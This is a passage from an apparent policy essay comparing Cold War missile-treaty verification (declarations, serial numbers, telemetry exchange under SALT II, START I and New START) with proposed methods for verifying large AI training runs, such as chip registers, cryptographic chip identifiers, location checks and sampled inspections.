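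The list matters even more when no notice arrives. If a satellite finds an unfamiliar data centre drawing 150 megawatts that the country was required to declare, its absence from the list is a breach, whatever its chips were doing. The discovery would not prove a breach if the country only had to announce training runs, because the site may not be training a model.

A country could still hide a large training run at a declared site. Over a full year, the 100,000 chips could perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP, and the example run would use only 40% of that, leaving enough for an unannounced second run of the same size. The list sets an upper limit on what a country could have trained at its declared sites, and a tighter limit would require records of what the chips did.

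Updates would need a different rule from New START's. In 2011, the two countries together declared 1,989 launchers and bombers, and the example site alone has about 50 times as many chips. Operators replace faulty chips all the time, so a notice for every change would overwhelm the receiver. The number would be manageable if operators reported only when a site's total had changed by more than a tenth or when a new site opened. A company might then avoid reporting by expanding in steps of 9%, so operators should measure each change from the last declared figure, not from last week's count. A full renewal every six months would cover any changes still unreported.

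A dispute like the one over Trident is likely with AI training sites. A company might say it had converted a training site to run finished models for customers by removing the fast links between the chips, and ask to take the site off the list. Its engineers could restore the links within weeks. It would be simpler to keep every large site on the list until its chips are gone, whatever the owner says the site is for. New START did something similar with closed bases, which stayed on record as former sites and remained open to inspection.

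### The date of the first list

Announcing a baseline date gives owners time to prepare for it. A government that wanted to keep 100,000 chips off its list could copy each of the Soviet manoeuvres. It could ship the chips to a country outside the agreement, transfer them to its defence ministry if military sites were exempt, or sell them to an ally that would let its companies keep using them. If the list covered only working data centres, it could also leave new chips in their boxes. A few hundred shipping containers of servers look like any other cargo, so moving them would be harder to detect than moving a column of tanks on railway wagons, which is easy to photograph.

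Wider definitions would close most of these routes. The list could cover military sites, chips that a country's companies own or rent abroad, and chips in storage, just as New START counted missiles that were not in a silo. The governments could also choose a date from before the talks became public, so that owners could not move chips in response, but this would work only if companies had kept reliable records for that date.

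How hard a government would try to cheat depends on what the list is used for. The Soviet Union moved its tanks because it would otherwise have had to destroy many of them. If a list of data centres were used only to support notices of training runs, members would not lose any chips by declaring them, so they would have less reason to hide them, though they might still want secrecy. That would change if they expected a cap later. They would want to declare too little if the cap was a fixed number, and might buy chips early and hide them, but they would have a reason to declare too much if it was a percentage cut from the declared total.

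Chips are easier to track than tanks in one respect, because private companies sell them and keep accounts. Suppose manufacturers' records show that they delivered 2 million large AI chips to a country, and the country's list, together with reported exports and scrapped chips, accounts for 1.7 million. The gap of 300,000 is three times the size of the example site, and the other side can ask where those chips went. This comparison would miss smuggled chips and chips that a state-owned factory made without reporting them. Without a serial number for each chip, inspectors also could not tell which chips were missing, or whether the owner had shown them the same ones at two sites.

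## Serial numbers on missiles and on AI chips

An owner can exchange one missile for another, and a count will still match its declaration. Serial numbers let inspectors notice the exchange.

### The numbering rules

START I required unique identifiers only on ICBMs for mobile launchers, and the identifier was the missile's alphanumeric production number. The owner applied it "using its own technology", according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*, so neither side had to let the other attach anything to its missiles.

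Many mobile missiles travel in a launch canister, a closed tube from which the crew fires them. For missiles that existed when the two presidents signed the treaty in 1991, the owner had to number only the canister. For later missiles, it had to number both the canister and the missile's first stage, and tell the other side which numbers went together. Where the other side kept monitors at the factory gate, the owner also had to give them the number before the missile left. If a crew later took one of the newer missiles out of its canister to destroy it, inspectors could check that the two numbers were still the declared pair. They had no such check for the older missiles, so an owner could have swapped the missile inside a canister without changing the number inspectors read.

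New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required an identifying number on every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber, old or new, and barred the owner from changing it. The owner put a missile's number on its first stage and repeated it on any canister or container and, once the missile was loaded, on or near the launcher. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that without these copies, inspectors could have read the number only after the missile was removed. The United States planned to use tail numbers for its bombers.

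### How an inspector used a number

New START inspectors could wait up to four hours after landing to name the site they wanted to inspect. At a missile base, they could read the serial number of the deployed missile they had picked for the warhead count, and the serial numbers of all the non-deployed missiles there. Their escort chose where they stood, but the serial number had to be visible from that spot.

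Suppose the list shows one missile in storage at a base, number 417, but inspectors find only number 418 there. A count would show nothing wrong. If the list has 418 at another base, the host may have moved it in the past few days and not yet sent the notice. If 418 is not on the list, either the host has a missile it never declared or a clerk made a mistake. In both cases, the inspectors can also ask where 417 has gone.

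### What a number cannot prove

An owner that assigns its own serial numbers can put the same number on two missiles. If the list places missile 417 at one base, inspectors who saw a second 417 elsewhere would know something was wrong. But the owner could keep the duplicate at a secret site and swap it in at the base after the original broke down, and inspectors would find the number they expected.

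Inspectors also cannot use serial numbers to detect a missile that has none. If a government builds an extra missile at an undeclared plant, every number at its declared bases can still be correct. The other side has to find that missile by satellite or through an informer.

A serial number also doesn't show what a missile or bomber carries, so inspectors had to count the re-entry vehicles separately. In the dispute over the 41 converted B-52H bombers, tail numbers could show which aircraft the United States had converted, but not whether they could still carry nuclear weapons.

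New START added seals for some American bombers in long-term storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. The aircraft were already closed up against dust and heat. Russian inspectors could look inside the weapons bays of one aircraft of each type, read the numbers on the rest, and put their own tamper-proof seals on the bays. On later visits they only had to check that the seals were intact. A seal made by the other side would be harder for the owner to copy, and an intact seal was evidence that nobody had opened the bay since the last visit.

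### Serial numbers and keys on chips

Manufacturers already give AI chips serial numbers, but a smuggler can print a false label as easily as a government can paint a false number on a missile. Newer chips have a better identifier. Nvidia's terms for its confidential computing service mention a key pair unique to each device and certificates that identify the individual chip.

A key pair consists of two numbers, a secret key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone may know. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that this public key belongs to a real chip. Someone who copies the label but not the secret key cannot produce a valid signature.

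Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can impersonate the chip, and MIRI points out that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring tool can use such keys to check the authenticity of its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not of the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A register might therefore have to accept weaker proof for older chips, as START I did for missiles built before 1991.

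Under the missile treaties, the Soviet Union numbered its own missiles, but identifying a Chinese company's Nvidia chips would depend on certificates from an American manufacturer. The United States would likewise have to rely on certificates from Huawei, a Chinese company, for the chips Huawei makes. An agreement would probably have to let each side's engineers examine how the other's manufacturers create and install the chips' keys.

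### Location checks and American law in 2026

The same signed reply can help locate a chip. A server at a known location sends the random number and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

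Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writes that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but may not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. If someone extracts a chip's key, a computer at the approved site can answer for the chip while it runs in another country.

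On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia had first presented this kind of software as an optional service for monitoring the condition of a company's chips. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software uses signal delays and server data to estimate where the chips are.

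TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the example run would use. Nvidia also planned to inspect chips in person after delivery. It had not said when the new requirement would start or what would happen to a customer that refused.

Congress was meanwhile considering the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, but the act was not yet law.

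Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to require some way of detecting whether advanced chips sent abroad had been diverted to countries such as China. The committee's text, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would accept periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site as an alternative to a location signal, and would give the department up to a year to act. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the auditors arrived.

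The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company's announcement later that month supports his account, at least for customers who cooperate.

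Even if the bill passed, it would provide only part of what an exchange of notices would need. It covers chips abroad, so it would not apply to the example run in the United States. It is meant to help American officials catch smugglers, and would not give another government a list of chips to check.

### A register for millions of chips

Under New START, each side had only hundreds of deployed missiles and bombers, which usually stayed with the same armed forces for decades. AI chips are far more numerous. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, puts Huawei's shipments within China at 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026. According to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), congressional records show that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 chip exports to Chinese companies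 between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of those chips may not have reached China.

A chip may go from its manufacturer to a server maker and then to a cloud company, which may rent it out, send it back for repair or sell it. A register of owners would need a report from both the seller and the buyer each time a chip changed hands, much as a government under New START reported when a missile left one site and when it reached another. If a country had 2 million large AI chips and 5% of them changed hands or broke down each year, the register would have to record 100,000 changes a year, or about 270 a day, far more than the number of notices under New START.

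Software could easily handle that number, but it would depend on owners to report honestly. A company that scraps a broken chip should have to return it or prove that it was destroyed. Otherwise, a smuggler could report working chips as broken and sell them.

The register would also have to define what counts as a chip. Under New START, the serial number belonged to the missile's first stage, so a missile kept its number if a crew replaced a part above it. An AI server contains processors, memory, circuit boards and network cards, and technicians may replace any of them. The processor would be the best part to register, because it does most of the computing and can hold the secret key.

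### Naming the chips in a notice

Once every chip has a registered number, the company in the example could attach to its notice a list of the 100,000 chips it plans to use. At 20 characters a chip, the list would be about two megabytes. The register would then mark those chips as committed from 10 March to 2 August 2027.

Suppose a second company announces a run starting in May and lists 60,000 of the same chips. The register would show the overlap at once. If the second notice is correct, the first company has only 40,000 chips left and cannot finish by 2 August as planned, so one of the companies must correct its notice. The register would also show a conflict if an owner reported that the chips were in Texas and a notice listed them in Norway.

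A company could still get around this by declaring more chips than the run uses. If the run needed 100,000 chips at a utilisation of 0.4, the company could declare 133,000 at 0.3 and use the other 33,000 for something else. The declared run would take the same time and reach the same total computation. An outsider could not estimate utilisation precisely enough to notice the false figure. Catching this would require records of what the chips had computed.

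The list would also be more sensitive than the short notice, because anyone who could look up the chips in the register would know which site to attack. The company could give the full list to its own government, which would check for overlaps and pass on only the number of chips. The other government would then have to trust that check unless it could inspect some of the chips itself.

### How many chips to check

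Inspectors would not need to examine all 100,000. Suppose 5% of the chips at a site are missing from the register. A chip picked at random then has a 95% chance of being registered, and the chance that 20 picks are all registered is 0.95^20. The inspectors therefore find at least one unregistered chip with a probability of

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

For a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, they would have to check 59 chips, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. That number depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the site, and 59 checks would do almost as well at a site with a million chips as at one with 100,000.

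| Share missing from the register | Missing chips at a site of 100,000 | Chance of finding one in 20 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2% | About 3,000 |

Inspectors could probably ignore the last row. A hundred chips of this kind would need almost 400 years to complete the example run.

The calculation holds only if the inspectors choose the chips, can enter every room, and give the owner no time to rearrange them. If the owner puts all 5,000 unregistered chips in a hall the inspectors cannot enter, they will find none, however many chips they check elsewhere.

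Checking the chips at a site against the register also doesn't show whether any have left. To find that out, the inspectors have to pick 59 entries from the register and ask to see those chips. If the owner has sold 5% of the registered chips to a smuggler, the inspectors again have a 95% chance of noticing. They should require a signed reply from each chip, because the owner could put the missing chips' labels on others.

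Neither method finds an undeclared site. Suppose a country has 2 million chips, with 1.9 million registered at declared sites and 100,000 unregistered in a secret data centre. Although 5% of the country's chips are unregistered, none of them are at the declared sites, so no number of checks there would find one.

### Smuggled chips and registration at the factory

Evidence of smuggling suggests that a secret site of this size is a realistic concern, although much of that evidence consists of allegations that no court has tested. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that month on the indictment of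 a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, in what appears to be the same case. In November 2025 prosecutors had charged three Chinese nationals with sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figure for sixteen H100s, $100 million buys about 3,200 chips. Eight networks that each spent only that much would have moved about 25,600 chips, a quarter of the number in the example run. Smuggled chips may well cost more, which would lower the figure, and undiscovered networks would raise it.

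MIRI replies that the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated in a few companies, so chips are easier to secure there than after they have spread. It therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects.

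If manufacturers registered every chip before it left the factory, the 100,000 chips in the secret data centre would be on the register, and their last recorded owner would have to produce them or explain where they went. Inspectors would know which chips were missing, though still not where the data centre was. Registration would have helped in a case like Super Micro's, in which prosecutors allege that the chips went astray after the manufacturer had sold them.

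Factory registration doesn't cover chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist rather than their share of the total. A group that collects 100,000 old chips can carry out the example run whether the world has 5 million registered chips or 50 million. They propose that governments search for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The Senate passed a separate bill in 2026 that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers.

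The scheme also has a growing gap because it doesn't cover chips from manufacturers outside it. The Townhall article warns that strict American rules could drive customers to Chinese suppliers, as it says they did with satellites. After 1998, when Congress put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles, foreign companies began to sell satellites with no American parts. If only American companies registered their chips, buyers could avoid the register by choosing Huawei's.

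An agreement between the United States and China could close this gap by covering both countries' manufacturers, with monitors at the factories as under START I. Monitoring the production of Nvidia's chips would be awkward because they are made largely in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan would have to agree to admit Chinese monitors, or China would have to accept another party's count of the chips.

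## Telemetry exchange under START I and New START

An inspector can identify a missile by its serial number but can't learn from it how much the missile can carry. The best evidence of that capacity comes from flight-test telemetry, which anyone within range of the signal can record.

### What a recording reveals

*New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a State Department fact sheet from the day the treaty was signed, lists acceleration, temperatures and stage separation times as data that a missile's instruments commonly measure. An outsider learns the most from the acceleration. In flight, an accelerometer measures the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass. The mass falls as the engine burns fuel, so if the thrust stays steady, the reading rises.

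Suppose the reading triples while the last stage burns. The missile then weighs a third of what it weighed when that stage ignited. If an analyst estimates from the stage's size that it burned 8 tonnes of fuel, the mass left at the end is

8 ÷ (3 − 1) = 4 tonnes.

Subtracting 1 tonne for the empty stage leaves 3 tonnes for the warheads and the equipment that carries and releases them. Arms negotiators call this the throw-weight.

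Analysts can use the same measurements to count the warheads a missile releases, because each release makes the acceleration jump. A missile with several warheads carries them on a small final section, usually called the bus, which aims and releases them one at a time. If a loaded bus weighing 1.5 tonnes accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and then drops a 300-kilogram warhead, the same thrust will accelerate it at 1.25 metres per second squared.

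The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign signals for the United States, took charge of American telemetry collection in 1959. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard 2016), a history published by the agency, lists what its analysts wanted to know about Soviet missiles, including range, accuracy, reliability and lifting power. In the late 1960s the agency installed a collection system on Shemya Island in Alaska, close enough to pick up signals from Soviet ICBMs coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula. Soviet ships intercepted telemetry from American tests over the Pacific. Both countries would have collected telemetry without any treaty, but the treaties also gave them limits to check.

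Neither side could intercept all of the other's telemetry. The radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile launched from deep inside the Soviet Union was below the horizon for most receivers during the first part of its flight. The American stations best placed to pick up signals from that part were in northern Iran, and the United States lost them in the 1979 revolution.

### Encryption under SALT II

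SALT I, the 1972 agreement that first limited long-range missiles, did not mention telemetry. Each side promised only not to hinder the other's sensors through deliberate concealment. When the Soviet Union encrypted some of its test data, the United States raised the matter in the joint commission that handled complaints. The problem returned in December 1978, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was negotiating SALT II. According to the press report *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of the SS-18, its heaviest ICBM.

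SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed six months later, contained a compromise. Each side could transmit its telemetry by any method, including encryption, but could not deliberately deny the other side information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty (quoted in Bernard). Because the treaty restricted throw-weight and the number of warheads on a missile, a government that encrypted acceleration data was probably breaking the rule, though it could freely encrypt the temperature of a guidance computer. But the other side couldn't tell which of these measurements an encrypted signal contained.

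In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that Soviet encryption violated this commitment, which was political rather than legal because the United States had never ratified SALT II. American officials complained about tests of several new missiles, including the SS-24 and SS-25 ICBMs, for which they had no other normal source of the encrypted data.

The SS-25 shows why this mattered. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, and the Soviet Union had named the SS-24. It described the SS-25 as an improved version of the older SS-13. The treaty allowed such improvements only if they changed the throw-weight and certain other features by no more than 5%. In the example above, that limit is 150 kilograms of throw-weight, but a 5% error in the fuel estimate alone would shift the result by 200 kilograms, so analysts needed every measurement they could get. The United States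 concluded that the SS-25 was a forbidden second new type, and the Soviet Union answered that the Americans had underestimated the throw-weight of the SS-13.

The Soviet Union replied that its encryption was not hiding anything the treaty required, and it asked the United States to name the measurements it was missing. American officials refused because the list would have revealed what American antennas could pick up and what American analysts could decode.

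Both the Soviet request and the refusal seemed reasonable. The problem was the wording, which made the legality of encryption depend on what the listening side needed, something that side could not safely reveal. A complete ban on encryption would have avoided the argument.

### What American intelligence wanted from START

The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs American spy satellites, argued in 1990 that a ban on encryption would not be enough. START's negotiators were considering a rule that missiles transmit their telemetry with at least one watt of power. The office's director warned against this rule in *DNRO-DCI Memo Re* (October 1990, since declassified in part). He wanted the treaty to require both sides to keep to "current practices", which would cover the signal's strength and other characteristics.

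The concern was evidently that a Soviet missile could satisfy the one-watt rule and still transmit more weakly than the missiles American satellites had been monitoring. The United States would then have had to pay for better equipment to keep collecting the telemetry it already received, and the memo mentions the need to avoid such costs. The director also expected trouble in the Senate, whose intelligence committee had already voiced doubts about monitoring START.

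His second request was for an exchange of telemetry data, in case the conditions for collecting it changed. A month later, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990) described what the United States was getting from Soviet signals, both during a test and from one launch to the next, as "adequate but not robust". It recommended exchanging tapes to enhance live collection.

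The agency therefore wanted both its own recordings and the owner's tapes. A tape could fill the gaps in the agency's recordings. The United States would have had to take the tape on trust if it had no recording of its own, but even a partial recording would let it check the matching parts of the tape and place more confidence in the rest.

The comparison was weaker than it looks, because Soviet engineers knew roughly where the American stations were. They could guess that the stations had received the first minute of a flight poorly and alter only that part of the tape. But a missile's speed in the second minute depends on its engines, mass and fuel in the first, so the altered data would have to be consistent with the genuine data that followed.

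### The rules of START I

START I required both a live broadcast and a tape for almost every flight test. Under Article X, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, a country that tested an ICBM or SLBM had to take measurements on board and broadcast all of them. It could choose what to measure, but it could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam that outsiders would miss, or store the data in a capsule instead of broadcasting it. The article also prohibited anything else that denied "full access", including methods the negotiators had not anticipated.

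Another rule barred the country from sending data about the stages or the bus through a transmitter in a re-entry vehicle. The treaty did not require anyone to explain the signals from re-entry vehicles, whose design was more sensitive. Without this rule, a government could have sent its acceleration data that way without explaining how to read it.

The exceptions covered at most eleven flight tests a year. If a type of missile had flown with a bus, no more than four of these tests could involve that type. A test that used both encryption and encapsulation counted as two.

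The State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) narrowed the exceptions further. A country could encrypt data only on missiles of former or retired types and on two tests a year of one current type. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the missile's front section, and only after that section had separated from the bus or the last stage. The country had to keep the same current type until it retired that missile, so it could not switch each year to the one it most wanted to hide.

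Encapsulation was needed for part of re-entry, when a vehicle falling back into the atmosphere heats the air around it into plasma, an electrically charged gas that blocks radio signals. The vehicle can store its measurements during this phase but cannot send them. Where possible, it had to broadcast before and after the plasma phase, and to repeat some of the stored measurements afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* gives the American government's explanation that these broadcasts helped the other side check that the tapes were authentic. The United States also won an exemption for its Minuteman II, which stored re-entry data throughout its flight and would have been expensive to redesign.

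None of these exceptions applied to the stages or the bus, so on every test the other side could receive the data it needed to calculate throw-weight and count the releases.

After the flight, the owner had to deliver four things through diplomatic channels, all at the same time:

- tapes of everything the missile had broadcast, and of any encapsulated data it had recovered
- a summary of each tape, with the type of missile, the date, the radio frequencies, and any gaps or poor stretches
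- the interpretive data
- an acceleration profile, a record of the missile's acceleration in three dimensions, at least five times a second and normally to within a tenth of a metre per second squared

The START I text, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set the deadline at 50 days after the flight. The joint commission that ran the treaty later extended it to 65 days.

The owner could send copies of the recordings instead of the originals and merge recordings from several stations into one. The State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information* adds that the acceleration profile had to continue for at least ten seconds after the missile finished releasing its warheads, unless the missile had by then stopped responding to control signals. This made it harder to leave out a late release by ending the record early.

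### The key to a tape

A telemetry tape is a long string of ones and zeros. The missile sends its measurements in a repeating pattern called a frame, which it divides into short groups of bits called words. Suppose a frame has 100 words of 8 bits each, and the missile sends 50 frames a second. The tape then holds

100 × 8 × 50 = 40,000 bits for every second of flight.

If word 17 holds the acceleration, the listener also needs to know the scale. An 8-bit word can hold a number from 0 to 255. If each unit stands for 0.4 metres per second squared, 150 means 60 metres per second squared. A listener who reads word 18 by mistake may take a fuel temperature for an acceleration.

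The interpretive data gave the number of bits in a word, words in a frame, and frames in a second, the bits that marked where a frame started, and any compression or error correction. It also gave the location of every measurement, but identified only those needed to work out acceleration, the separation of stages and the bus, and the release of warheads. The other measurements needed only a label, so an analyst might know that word 40 held "element 40" without learning that it was the pressure in a valve. The missile's owner thus explained what the other side needed for the treaty while keeping much of its engineering secret. SALT II had left each government to decide for itself where to draw that line.

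Bernard lists the difficulties analysts faced when they had only an intercepted signal. START I removed most of them.

| Difficulty with an intercepted signal | What START I supplied |
|---|---|
| Recognising which signal carries telemetry | Frequencies in the launch notice |
| Linking a signal to a particular test | Launch notice, and the date and missile type in the tape summary |
| Working out which part holds which measurement | Interpretive data |
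| Working out the coding and units | Interpretive data, with conversion factors for the named measurements |
| Learning the purpose of the test | Nothing |

Each side also needed a machine that could play the other's tapes. START I required each side to demonstrate its tapes and equipment within 120 days of signature, by 28 November 1991. In a letter of 26 November, the United States accepted a Soviet proposal on how to do this (Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, *Telemetric Playback Demonstration*, 1991). The two governments had also said they would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming their tests 120 days after signing, three years before the treaty took effect.

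Further demonstrations took place in Washington in August 1992 and in Moscow in January 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information*. Each country then had to deliver a first set of machines to the other, install them and make sure they worked, all at its own expense. The United States added some related equipment as a gesture of goodwill. Neither country had to translate the manuals it supplied.

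NSA received large Russian-built units with Russian manuals and spare parts, and used them to process Russian tapes, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*. Three of them are now in the agency's museum. The live recordings were also a check against the possibility that the Russian machines would deliberately misread the tapes.

If a tape was incomplete or its quality was too poor to process, the receiver could notify the owner through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The owner had 30 days, later extended to 45, to reply with an explanation or, if possible, a new copy. If the owner claimed that its recorder had failed, the receiver might get only an explanation. The receiver could take the matter to the joint commission, but no one could impose a penalty.

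The receiving country could not publish what it learned. The State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* reserved that right to the country that owned the missile. The secrecy probably made the exchange easier to accept, but historians can't check how good the tapes were.

### Complaints about missing tapes

The public record of compliance is thin. In August 2005 the State Department published *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005), a report that Congress requires. Its complaints about START I included Russia's failure to provide telemetry tapes from missile flight tests, according to The Washington Times (2010).

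The next edition did not appear until July 2010, after START I had expired and while the Senate was considering New START. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that the public version was 95 pages long and did not describe the unresolved issues. Rose Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator of New START and had an interest in defending it, called the issues minor and technical and said both sides had agreed to keep them confidential. Senator John McCain, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*, called Russia's wider record "a matter of significant concern." The report nevertheless found that Russia had stayed within START I's main limits.

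The Washington Times adds that the United States considered several newer issues closed, and that some others came from different readings of complicated rules. In August 2010, Russia published its own account of American breaches of arms agreements. Neither government has released enough to show how many tapes were late, missing or unreadable, or whether the 2005 complaint about tapes was ever settled.

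The complaint about the tapes shows one strength of the START I rule. Every flight test required a tape, and the United States knew about every test from the launch notice and its own sensors, so it could detect a missing tape by counting. Under SALT II, American analysts had first had to argue that they needed the data they could not read.

### The smaller exchange in New START

Telemetry was one of the last obstacles in the New START negotiations. Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia was testing new missiles, while the United States was mostly firing old ones to check that they still worked, so a full exchange would have revealed more about Russia's future forces than about America's.

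START I's telemetry rules lapsed in 2009, as Alberque and colleagues write, but New START had its own. Its Article IX, as quoted in the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, provided that the two sides would exchange telemetry "by mutual agreement" and "on a parity basis", meaning for an equal number of launches. Part Seven of the protocol and a separate annex set out the procedures.

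Under New START, the two countries could exchange telemetry from up to five launches each a year, including space launches that used an ICBM or SLBM or its first stage. Each spring, the treaty's joint commission was to discuss the previous year's launches and agree on a number. Each country then chose which of its own launches to share data from. In practice, they settled on one launch each a year.

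Under the annex, published by the Defense Department, a country that listed telemetry frequencies in its launch notice because it might share the data could not encrypt the signal or otherwise deny access to it. For any other launch, it could use "any method" of denying access. The country therefore had to decide before each launch whether it might share the telemetry, but it could leave several launches open and pick the least revealing one to share the following year. The other side could at least tell from the notice which launches' telemetry it would not be able to read.

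The data also arrived much later than under START I, which had allowed 65 days after a flight. New START gave the two sides 120 days from the start of each year to discuss the previous year's launches, and another 60 days to deliver the recordings once they had agreed how many to exchange. If they agreed at the end of the 120 days, the recording of a launch in early January 2015 would have been due in late June 2016, almost 18 months after the flight.

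| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Launches shared | Every flight test | Up to five a year, one in practice |
| Who chose them | Nobody | The country that launched them |
| Encryption | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned only on launches that might be shared |
| Handed over | Tapes, summaries, interpretive data, acceleration profile | Recordings, summaries, interpretive data |
| Names of the key measurements | Required | Not expressly required |
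| Deadline | 65 days after the flight (at first 50) | 60 days after the yearly decision |
| Playback machines | The supplier paid for the first sets | The receiver paid |

New START's list of interpretive data repeats START I's almost word for word on frames, words and coding, but omits the requirement to name the measurements of acceleration, separation and release and to give their units. Russia and the United States may have supplied the names anyway, since the treaty presents the list as incomplete and the State Department expected the data to provide useful information about performance. A good analyst could also have found the acceleration by comparing the recording with radar tracks. But a country that wanted to disclose as little as possible had a stronger argument for withholding the names under New START than under START I.

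New START required a country to send a complete set of interpretive data for each launch, whereas START I had let it refer the other side to data sent for an earlier test. The stricter rule made sense when a year or more might pass between recordings of the same kind of missile.

The exchange stopped in 2023, when the United States began withholding its telemetry in response to Russia's suspension of the treaty.

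### Old missiles and new ones

Critics saw each country's right to choose which launches to share data from as the main weakness. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, predicted that Russia would share data from its ageing missiles and withhold data from development tests of new ones, which it could legally encrypt. It also called the agreement on one exchange a year a bad precedent.

Suppose a country makes ten launches in a year, eight of an old missile and two of a new one. If the other side picked one launch at random, it would have a 20% chance of getting the new missile. With five random picks, the chance of getting it at least once would be

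1 − (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ≈ 78%.

When the owner picks, the chance can be zero in both cases, because eight launches of the old missile are enough to fill a quota of five. Asking for more exchanges would therefore have helped the United States very little unless it could also have chosen some of them. Choosing afterwards would have been useful only if the owner had left the signal unencrypted or had to hand over the key.

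The State Department replied that verifying New START did not require telemetry. START I had banned increasing the throw-weight of heavy ICBMs and flight-testing a missile with more re-entry vehicles than the warheads the treaty attributed to it. Analysts needed acceleration data to check compliance with both bans. New START dropped these rules and placed no limit on new types of missile. Its warhead limit applied to the number actually loaded, so inspectors counted the re-entry vehicles on a missile at its base.

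This answers the charge that Russia could use encryption to hide a breach of the treaty, but not the complaint about what the United States would learn. The fact sheet gives openness as the purpose of the exchange, and a recording of an old missile, which American analysts may have studied for fifteen years under START I, adds little openness. The exchange gave each side the least information about the missiles it was least familiar with.

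The United States was probably sensible to give up most of the telemetry exchange. Russia had wanted no exchange at all, and by holding out for START I's rules, the United States could have lost the inspections and notifications that, unlike telemetry, New START's limits depended on. Still, New START should not count as evidence that governments will share honest records of their most important tests, because it did not require them to.

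### When a receiver could believe the data

The exchanges were most credible when the receiver could compare the owner's recording with its own. Without its own recording, a receiver can check only whether the data is internally consistent, and anyone who receives a company's training logs is in the same position. START I protected independent recording by banning encryption, jamming and narrow-beam transmission of the signal. The treaty would have been much weaker if it had allowed encryption and required only that the owner hand over its tapes.

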